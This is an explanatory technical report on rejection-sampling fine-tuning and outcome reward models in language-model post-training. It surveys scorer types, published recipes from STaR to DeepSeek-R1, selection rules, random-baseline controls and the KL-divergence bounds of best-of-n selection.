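# Rejection sampling and outcome reward models in language model post-training

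## What rejection sampling and outcome rewards are for

Rejection sampling makes training data for a language model from the model's own output. A developer draws several answers to each question, scores them, keeps the best and trains the model on those. The scores can come from an outcome reward model, a second model trained to estimate whether a whole answer ends up correct. Both methods are part of post-training, which comes after a language model's first and largest stage of training.

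### What pretraining leaves undone

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, so it learns to continue documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling statute and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

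*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) lists other problems with pretrained models. They may reply to a question with more questions, because their training text contains lists of questions. They also follow instructions poorly, invent plausible names and facts, and produce offensive text. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), multi-step reasoning rarely emerges from pretraining alone either, because the data seldom contain the task-specific patterns or feedback it needs.

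Researchers disagree somewhat about how far post-training adds new abilities and how far it only brings out those the pretrained model already has. The question matters for rejection sampling because the method can only select from completions the model already produces. Lambert argues that pretraining sets most of a model's potential, and cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. But Lambert expects this view to hold only for light post-training recipes. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and developers have since devoted a larger share of compute to post-training.

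### The basic vocabulary

The running example is a problem from GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The problem's text is the **prompt**, the input to the model. The **completion** is the text the model generates in reply, such as "4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96, 96 ÷ 16 = 6".

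The **policy** is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over completions. Its pass rate on a prompt is the share of its completions that are correct. If half of its completions for the cookie prompt end in 6, the correct answer, its pass rate on that prompt is 50 per cent. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. These products are tiny, so in practice one adds logarithms instead. In Patel's example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens gives a nine-word sentence a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

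**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to assign higher probability to given completions. After training on the cookie prompt with the worked solution above, the model is more likely to write that solution. SFT minimises the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens. Patel points out that pretraining uses the same objective, but on far more text of lower quality.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earn more, rather than imitating given completions. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It first switches the heater on and off at random, then gradually settles on heating when the room is cold. For a language model, the action is usually a whole completion, and the reward comes once, at the end.

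**KL divergence**, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)], measures how far a distribution P has moved from another distribution Q. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. If a model had only two possible completions, each with probability 0.5, and training changed the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one would be 0.37 nats. The fixed starting point is called the **reference model**. Many methods maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The developer sets β, and a large value keeps the policy close to the reference model.

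### Why the training needs a signal

SFT requires completions worth imitating. Patel notes that relatively little of the world's text is in question-and-answer form, and that paying people to write more is slow and expensive. Picking the best of several answers is much easier than writing a good one, and the model can generate the candidates itself, which takes only computation.

The model's own output, however, carries no new information about quality. Fine-tuning a model on every completion it generates, with no selection, would on average move it towards the distribution it already has, including its errors. Any systematic improvement has to come from the rule used to judge which completions are good. Reinforcement learning depends just as much on such a rule, because the reward determines the direction and size of each update.

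### Four ways to score one problem

Here, a scorer is anything that assigns a score to a completion, and four kinds matter most. A **checker** is a program that decides correctness by a rule. An **outcome reward model (ORM)** is a learned scorer trained on one label per completion, which marks whether it ended correctly. A **process reward model (PRM)** is trained on labels for individual reasoning steps, and a **preference reward model** is trained on judgments of which of two completions is better. The table applies all four to three completions for the cookie problem. The checker's scores follow from its rule, and the others are invented to show the form each score takes.

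| Completion | Checker | ORM | PRM, step by step | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 2.1 |
| B: 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.4 |
| C: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.97, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.3 |

The checker compares the last number with the known answer, 6. For a programming task, it would run the code against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such scores as easy to obtain and scalable but sparse, since a single 0 or 1 doesn't show which step went wrong. The checker can also accept bad reasoning. Completion B adds four and two, which is nonsense as a solution but gives 6. B is therefore a false positive, a completion marked correct although its answer or its reasoning is wrong. Specifically, it contains a trace error, a wrong step on the way to a correct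 final answer. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by final answer lets such cases through.

An ORM usually gets its labels from a checker, but it is useful because the checker needs the answer key and the finished ORM does not. Cobbe and colleagues ran a checker over 100 completions for each training problem and trained a model on the resulting labels. On new problems, they drew 100 completions and returned the one that the trained model ranked highest. This improved on plain fine-tuning by about as much as they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. In principle, an ORM can also separate A from B. Adding the first two numbers fails on most word problems, so an ORM trained on many of them could learn to score that shortcut lower, even though the checker would label B "correct".

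The PRM gives a low score to C's second step, where C goes wrong. It also gives a low score to the third step, although 80 ÷ 16 is 5. This follows from a labelling rule in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), under which annotators marked the first major mistake and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Other PRMs use labels for each step considered on its own.

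A preference reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers one completion to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between their scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. C scores 0.7 higher than B, which corresponds to a 67 per cent chance that a judge prefers C. That is a reasonable prediction, since people may like to see the working, but it ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

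Many papers call a checker a "verifier", but that word is now too vague to be very useful. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it for exact matching of answers, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, running code, and a language model prompted to reply "YES" or "NO". Cobbe and colleagues used it for their trained scorer. This report uses "checker" only for programs that apply a rule, because one can read a rule and predict its mistakes, which is seldom possible with a neural network.

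### Two meanings of "outcome reward model"

The scorer that Cobbe and colleagues built was the first outcome reward model (ORM), though the name came later. After every token, it predicted how likely the finished solution was to be correct. It learned more slowly at first than a version that made a single prediction at the end of the solution, but it performed better in the end because the other version soon began to overfit. Uesato and colleagues introduced the name ORM the following year, for a model that predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and was always trained against the label for the final answer. Lambert uses the term only for a model that predicts correctness at each token, and notes that even the key papers differ in their details.

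Other writers use the term for any learned model that judges whether a completion is correct, and some use it more broadly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses ORM for any model that scores a complete response. The score can measure correctness, human preference or task-specific quality, or it can be a number extracted from a written judgment. Under this definition, all preference reward models are ORMs, so the term no longer distinguishes scoring whether an answer is correct from scoring whether people like it.

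This report's usage falls between the two. An ORM is a learned scorer trained on labels that record only whether the whole completion ended correctly. It may make predictions at every token, at every step, or once at the end. Some developers pair a correct completion with an incorrect one and train a Bradley–Terry model to prefer the correct one. Lambert classifies the result as a preference reward model because it is trained on pairwise comparisons, and this report does the same. "Outcome reward" is a broader term that also includes the 0 or 1 from a checker.

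### Three meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to sample from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. Patel traces it to John von Neumann in 1951. The method draws from a simpler distribution and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the target density to the simpler density, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly.

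Rejection sampling also works for language models. The policy that maximises expected score minus β times KL divergence from the reference model gives each completion a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β). One can sample from this policy by drawing completions from the reference model and accepting each with probability e^((score − maximum score)/β). *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) presents this rule as a folklore result. Suppose a checker scores correct completions 1 and wrong ones 0, half of the draws on the cookie problem are correct, and β is 0.5. The rule then accepts every correct completion and accepts wrong ones with probability e⁻², or 13.5 per cent, so 88 per cent of the accepted set is correct. With β at 0.1, it accepts about one in 22,000 wrong completions.

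With a learned scorer, exact rejection sampling rejects nearly every draw if typical completions score well below the maximum and β is small. Practitioners therefore take a fixed number of draws and keep the top one or the top few. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) say that most work on language models uses "rejection sampling" to mean this procedure, and show that it corresponds to the exact method as β goes to zero. They object that it relies too heavily on the reward model. This risks over-optimisation, where selecting or training too hard on a scorer raises the score while true quality falls.

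"Rejection sampling" can also mean a procedure for answering questions, better known as **best-of-n**: draw n completions for a prompt and return the one with the highest score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the term this way in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, then used a preference reward model to select among its answers. Human judges preferred the selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. Because best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, each new question requires another n completions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) therefore classes it as a way of using more computation at answer time.

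This report covers rejection sampling as a training method, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It draws and scores completions in the same way, then fine-tunes the model on the ones it keeps, so that a single draw from the new model should be better than one from the old. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. DeepSeek's developers applied it to a late checkpoint of R1 to build an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. On a smaller scale, *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the name for drawing one completion per GSM8K training problem and keeping it if the final answer matches the reference answer, which left between 4,000 and 7,000 problems, depending on the model.

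When the scorer is a checker and the developer keeps every correct completion, the training method is the same as statistical rejection sampling. For each prompt, the kept completions are exact draws from the reference model's distribution, restricted to correct answers. This is no longer true when the developer keeps only the completion that a learned scorer rates highest. The data then depend on both the scorer and the number of completions drawn.

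## Running one round of rejection sampling

Lambert points out in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook on post-training, that rejection sampling has no standard implementation. Published recipes differ at almost every step.

### Choosing prompts

The easiest source of prompts is an earlier SFT stage. Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. If the scorer is a checker, every prompt also needs a known answer or a set of tests. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on two datasets that meet this condition: MATH, with 7,500 competition problems for training, and the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 programming tasks. On MATH, as few as 1,000 problems were enough for a substantial gain.

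A preference reward model needs no answer key, so almost any request can serve as a prompt. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) took 82,147 prompts from a public set of conversations Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants.

When a checker does the scoring, a prompt that the model never solves yields no training data, and the model has little left to learn from a prompt that it always solves. A fixed list of prompts therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes gathering additional challenging prompts for each new round.

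### Sampling completions

The developer now sets n, the number of completions per prompt, and the temperature. Published values of n run from 1 to 100. Generating more completions improves the odds of finding a good one, but the compute required rises roughly in proportion.

Temperature controls how varied the completions are. At each step the model assigns every possible next token a number z, and the sampling software picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at T = 1. At T = 0.7 the split becomes 88 to 12, and at T = 1.3 it becomes 74 to 26. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

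A low temperature gives more correct completions, but they resemble one another. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off on GSM8K by drawing 100 completions per training problem from a fine-tuned version of Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At a temperature of 0.7, on average 88.7 completions were correct, but they contained only 2.78 different solutions. At a temperature of 1, 82.4 were correct, with 4.77 different solutions.

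Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a preference reward model. With eight completions per prompt, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 lowered the trained model's average reward slightly, from 2.20 to 2.14, and made its text more varied. Drawing 32 completions at the higher temperature raised the average reward to 2.29. They recommend using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensible text, and drawing more completions to make up for their lower average quality.

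The best sampling temperature also changes during training. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, plots the highest reward among up to 100 completions at several temperatures. For a model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta drew at least ten completions. Meta concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as the model changes.

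*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than greedy decoding, because the model more often reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. The strength of the starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. GPT-J, the model used in *STaR*, solved about 3 per cent of GSM8K problems before training, so many of its correct answers may have been luck. The weakest model that Yuan and colleagues sampled from solved 36 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also discarded any completion with an arithmetic mistake, which removed some of the lucky answers.

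### Scoring and selecting

The scorer then gives each completion a number. Here are invented scores for three prompts with four completions each. They could be an ORM's estimates of the probability that each completion is correct.

| Prompt | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 | Completion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

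Three common rules select different training sets from these twelve completions.

| Rule | Completions kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | A1, B2, C2 | 0.67 |
| Top three overall | A1, A2, B2 | 0.80 |
| Threshold: 0.6 or higher | A1, A2, B2, B3 | 0.75 |

Keeping the best completion per prompt preserves the mix of prompts, but it also keeps C2, which has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong if the ORM's estimates are accurate. Four of the nine discarded completions score higher than C2.

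Taking the top three overall gives the highest average but leaves out prompt C. The model is then not trained on the prompt it handles worst, and over thousands of prompts this rule tilts the training set towards easy ones. A threshold also drops C, but it makes the size of the training set depend on the scores, so a scorer that gives everything too high a score lets in more bad completions. Changing the rule from "0.6 or higher" to "above 0.6" would exclude B3.

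Both the overall ranking and the threshold rely on a score of 0.6 meaning the same thing for every prompt. That is reasonable to expect from a well-calibrated ORM but not from a preference reward model, which learns only from comparisons between completions for the same prompt. Such a model might give low scores to every completion for prompt C, so C2 might still be a good reply. Dong and colleagues cite this reliance on comparisons within a prompt as one reason to treat each prompt separately. Recipes with preference reward models generally keep the best completion for each prompt. The example script in *Model Alignment by Rejection Sampling*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's training software, draws eight completions per prompt and keeps one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers typically drew between 10 and 30 and kept the one their reward model ranked highest.

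A checker scores each completion 0 or 1, so it cannot rank the correct ones. If all of them are kept, easy prompts contribute far more training examples than hard ones. With 32 completions per prompt, a pass rate of 90 per cent yields about 29 correct completions, while 10 per cent yields about 3. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem, which would reduce the ratio in this example from about nine to one to about three to one.

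### Removing duplicates and unreadable text

Many of the correct completions for a prompt are the same solution in slightly different words. Yuan and colleagues extracted the list of equations from each correct completion and kept one completion per distinct list. For the cookie problem, two completions that compute 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 12 = 96 and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 count as duplicates. A completion that computes 2 × 12 = 24, 4 × 24 = 96 and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 is kept as a second solution. They counted 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different so that the model would learn that the order does not matter.

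For LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in the study, removing duplicates left 5.25 different solutions per problem out of 53.3 correct ones. Training on the smaller set gave higher accuracy for three of the four models compared, but the differences were small, so the main benefit is much shorter training. Yuan and colleagues infer that the number of different solutions predicts the accuracy gain much better than the number of training examples does.

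Developers also filter out completions with defects that a checker ignores. A completion can repeat itself for pages, switch languages or keep reasoning long after it has found the answer, and still end with the right number. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes handwritten text-matching rules that remove endless repetition and overthinking.

### Fine-tuning, and from which checkpoint

The last step is ordinary SFT on the kept completions. Developers differ on whether to mix in human-written solutions. Yuan and colleagues added the model's solutions to the human ones in GSM8K, while Singh and colleagues left human solutions out. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues trained one copy of a model on human solutions to about 5,000 MATH problems, one per problem, and another copy on one correct solution per problem that the model had written. The second copy did better. Singh and colleagues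 suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write anyway.

A harder choice is which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's weights, to start from. The first round may have only one candidate. From the second round on, the developer must choose which checkpoint generates the completions and which one to train afterward.

The latest checkpoint is usually the better choice for generating completions. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that sampling from it was far more sample-efficient than returning to the starting checkpoint each time.

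Training can continue from the current checkpoint or restart from an earlier one. Dong and colleagues continued from the current model, fine-tuning it on the best completions for 2,048 prompts before moving on to the next batch. Each step takes little compute and builds on the one before, but any damage also carries over. Restarting from the original model removes both the damage and the progress, so the model has to learn everything again from the new dataset.

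Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming tasks. Both gave similar results on APPS, the dataset used for training. Restarting from the base model worked substantially better on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. The comparison covers one model and one kind of task, but other developers have restarted for similar reasons, including Zelikman and colleagues, who wanted to avoid overfitting.

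Restarting does not prevent forgetting if the training data are too narrow. *Llama 2* reports that each new version of the chat model started from the base model. Meta trained the third version only on completions from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best completions from all earlier rounds to the training set. The paper reports that this fixed the problem and brought considerable improvements, but gives no figures.

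### From STaR to Llama 2

The procedure took its present form over about two years. STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") started from a pretrained model and a few worked examples in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues had the model write one solution per question, kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. In a step called rationalisation, they took the questions the model got wrong, gave it the correct answers as hints, asked for reasoning that led to those answers, and removed the hints before training.

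On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 68.8 per cent without rationalisation and 72.5 per cent with it. After training on the answers alone, GPT-J scored 60 per cent and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73 per cent. On GSM8K, rationalisation raised the score only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent. It may also do harm, since Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it greatly increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but wrong reasoning, and they left it out.

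Yuan and colleagues' version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), drew 100 completions per problem and kept every different correct solution, without the hints or the repeated rounds. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. Pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3 per cent, because different models tend to find different solutions. LLaMA-33B gained nothing from its own completions at a temperature of 0.7 (54.6 to 54.5 per cent), because its correct solutions were too similar.

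RAFT, short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", replaced the answer key with a preference reward model, which extended the method to open-ended conversation. It also switched to small batches and continuous training. Dong and colleagues raised the average reward of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on new prompts from 0.77 to 2.29. The same reward model selected the training data and scored the results, so the increase is weak evidence of better conversation. People and GPT-4 also favoured the RAFT model's replies over those of models trained by reinforcement learning.

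ReST-EM, the method Singh and colleagues used in *Beyond Human Data*, again relied on checkers and repeated rounds, but with larger models and harder problems. Its name combines ReST, an earlier method that mixed human-written text into the data and continued from the latest checkpoint, with expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure. ReST-EM improved accuracy on MATH by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 points for the largest one. Yuan and colleagues had seen smaller gains for better models on GSM8K, so the benefit seems to depend on how much room for improvement the problems leave.

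Meta's developers applied the method to a full chat model, Llama 2, using reward models trained on human preferences. Only the largest version (70 billion parameters) generated completions. The smaller versions trained on its selected output, so rejection sampling also passed abilities from the large model to the small ones. According to *Llama 2*, rejection sampling was the only method of this kind through the fourth of five versions. After that, the developers followed it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

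| Method | Completions per prompt | What it keeps | Checkpoint it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint if the first is wrong | Correct answers | Original model |
| RFT | 100 | Every different correct solution | Pretrained model, one round |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | Highest reward | Current model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Up to 10 correct solutions | Base model |
| Llama 2 | Several | Highest reward | Base model |

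### Repeated rounds as expert iteration

Repeated rounds of rejection sampling are a form of expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. Expert iteration combines a fast "apprentice" model with a slow search procedure to form an "expert" that makes better decisions than the apprentice alone. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert. Combining the improved apprentice with search then gives a stronger expert, and the cycle repeats. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR.

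In rejection sampling, the expert is the policy plus the scorer. Suppose the policy solves a problem 30 per cent of the time. With four completions and a reliable checker, the chance of finding at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. If training on the selected solutions raises the policy's pass rate to 40 per cent, the next expert will succeed 87 per cent of the time, again with four completions. The original version of expert iteration used tree search, which explores many continuations from each position. Independent sampling is simpler but gives a weaker expert.

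Singh and colleagues describe the same cycle mathematically. Let p₀(y) be the current policy's probability of completion y, and let r(y) be its non-negative score. The first half of a round defines a target distribution q(y) proportional to r(y) × p₀(y). When r is 0 or 1, q is the current policy restricted to correct completions. The second half trains a new policy p to match q as closely as possible, by maximising the average of r(y) × ln p(y) over completions from p₀. When r is 0 or 1, this is SFT on the correct completions.

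If both halves of a round are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee covers only the training prompts. In the experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the gain on new MATH problems came in the first round. On APPS, a second round made the model worse on new problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

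They also tested whether several rounds are better than one large one. On MATH, a single round with three times as many completions per problem reached 40.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.0 per cent after two normal rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. The 1.6-point advantage of three rounds over the single large one is small, and they lacked the resources to repeat the experiments and measure how much results vary by chance. Each round samples completions from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO keep sampling from the policy as it changes.

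### Pipelines in large models

In recent reasoning models, rejection sampling usually sits between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage produces a model that reasons well but may write badly. Rejection sampling selects that model's best outputs to form a clean dataset, and a model trained on this dataset enters the second stage.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two uses of the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The first was to collect the few thousand readable examples they needed to start from. They sampled several completions per prompt at a temperature of 1 from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then polished the text.

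The second use was much larger. After the first stage of reinforcement learning on R1 itself, DeepSeek sampled multiple completions for each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. When a fixed rule could not grade an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared the completion with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. It then added about 200,000 examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering, many of them from the existing training data of DeepSeek-V3.

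| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The full set contains 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens. The checkpoint trained on it did better than the previous one on several tests. Its score rose from 25.6 to 44.8 per cent on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, and from 74.0 to 78.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On C-Eval, which uses Chinese exam questions, it fell from 91.9 to 86.4 per cent. Because the dataset mixed selected completions with other material, these changes do not measure the effect of rejection sampling alone. Guo and colleagues attribute the programming gain largely to the added software engineering data.

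The model that generates the completions need not be an earlier version of the model trained on them. For DeepSeek-V3, the developers first trained separate expert models for areas such as code and mathematics, then used rejection sampling on the experts' output to create training data for the final model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the goal was to get the accuracy of an early R1 model without its long-winded style.

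Tencent Robotics X and the Hy Vision Team (2026) used rejection sampling to train *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots and other agents that move through physical space. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the team drew four completions per query and applied three filters. First, the answer had to reach a minimum score under the rules used to compute rewards during reinforcement learning. For a predicted path, that score depends on how closely it follows the reference path. Second, a language model judged whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on the image. Third, the team favoured queries whose completions agreed on the answer.

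About one million examples passed. At four completions per query, that implies at least 250,000 queries. The agreement filter removes some lucky guesses, but it also favours queries the model already answers reliably, so it probably makes the dataset easier. The team then went back to the pretrained checkpoint instead of continuing from the reinforcement learning model, whose output they considered too narrow. They mixed the new examples with others that had answers but no reasoning, and ran the cycle once. The finished model averaged 65.6 per cent on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 per cent for the strongest competitor of similar size. That result reflects the entire pipeline, including a second stage of reinforcement learning after the rejection sampling.

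The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes four such cycles, with consistent improvements across the rounds. After each stage of reinforcement learning, the new model's correct answers to hard prompts were added to the SFT data for the next version.

### Testing whether the scorer helps

A model can improve after a round of rejection sampling for reasons unrelated to the scorer. Fine-tuning on its own completions can teach it to present answers in the expected format. Sampling at a temperature below 1 and training on the result also concentrates the model's probability on its most likely answers, regardless of which completions the developer keeps. If a stronger model wrote the completions, even a random selection of them may help.

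One can test whether selection helped by training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen completions from the same pool, with the same training settings. Lambert provides code for this experiment on GSM8K, with a random baseline for each selection rule. Best per prompt is compared with one random completion per prompt, and top k overall is compared with k random completions from the whole pool. Because the stored completions and scores can be reused, the control requires only one more fine-tuning run. If the model trained on selected completions does not beat the one trained on random completions on new problems, either the scorer does not separate good completions from bad ones or the completions in the pool differ too little for selection to help.

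An overall ranking selects prompts as well as completions, so a further control is useful. In the example with prompts A, B and C, the top three completions have an average score of 0.80, while three random completions from the pool would average 0.43. Part of that gap comes from dropping prompt C. The further control keeps the same mix of prompts as the top three, with two random completions from A and one from B, and would average 0.54. About 30 per cent of the gap is due to the choice of prompts, and the rest to the choice of completions. A developer who trains a model on each of the three sets can see whether accuracy follows the same pattern.

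*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2027) ran such a control on a system that predicts which video game product a customer will review next. GPT-5.4 wrote five pieces of reasoning about each customer's history, and the scorer measured how much each piece raised the log-probability of the correct product. The researchers then trained three models. For each customer, the first model used a random piece, the second used the first piece with a positive score, and the third used the highest-scoring piece, provided its score was positive. All three models then went through the same reinforcement learning.

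They measured the results with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the correct product is ranked first, falls as the product moves down the list and is 0 when it is outside the top ten. Random selection averaged 0.0587, the first positive piece 0.0594 and the best piece 0.0746, which is 27 per cent above random. A separate run with only one piece of reasoning per history scored 0.0571. A random choice among five should be no better than a single draw, so the difference of 0.0016 is a rough estimate of the noise. The gain from choosing the best piece is about ten times as large, while the gain from choosing the first positive piece is within the noise.

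This is one experiment on one dataset, with reasoning from a stronger model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. The filter failed because about 94 per cent of the pieces had a positive score, so it rejected very little. A checker has the same problem on easy prompts. If the policy's pass rate is 94 per cent, keeping only correct completions removes about one in 17.

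## Deciding how many completions to sample and for which prompts

Increasing the number of completions per prompt, n, takes more compute and also changes the training data. When a learned scorer selects the completions, a larger n makes selection stricter, so the kept completions are less typical of the model. If a checker is used instead, the larger n mainly increases the number of prompts with at least one correct completion.

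### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Suppose a scorer gives every possible completion for a prompt a different score. We can arrange the completions from lowest to highest score along a line from 0 to 1, with each taking up a length equal to its probability under the reference model. Picking a uniformly random point on the line and taking the completion there is the same as sampling from the model. Best-of-n picks n such points independently and returns the completion at the rightmost one.

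Completions can be laid end to end from 0 to 1, worst to best, each occupying a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling a completion is then the same as picking a point uniformly at random, and best-of-n returns the completion at the rightmost of n points. That point lies below u only if all n points do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n returns a completion whose stretch runs from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and gives an example with three completions. From worst to best, their probabilities are 30, 60 and 10 per cent, so their stretches end at 0.3, 0.9 and 1. With n = 4, best-of-n returns them with probabilities of 0.8, 64.8 and 34.4 per cent.

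The same picture gives the KL divergence from the reference model. If every completion is very improbable, the stretches are so short that we can work with the points themselves. The rightmost of the n points has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at position u, while a single random point has density 1. The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over rightmost points, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

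The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the best-of-n completion scores higher than a single new draw from the reference model. The n + 1 draws are independent and equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n selects from n of them, so it wins with probability n/(n+1).

| n | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

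Going from 16 to 64 completions quadruples sampling compute and adds 1.3 nats of drift, but raises the win rate by only four points. The win rate is based on the scorer's own scores, and true quality can fall at large n even as the win rate rises.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely completions, one with a score of 0 and the other with a score of 1. Best-of-n returns the worse completion only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Even with unlimited draws, selection only raises the better completion's probability from 0.5 to 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. The win rate against the original model never exceeds 75 per cent, because half of that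 model's draws are also the better completion and a tie counts as half a win.

The formula is accurate when n times the probability of the returned completion is far below 1. This condition holds for most long solutions, since a model rarely writes the same thousands of tokens twice, but not for questions with short, predictable answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula gave a result well above the true value even when n was about 20.

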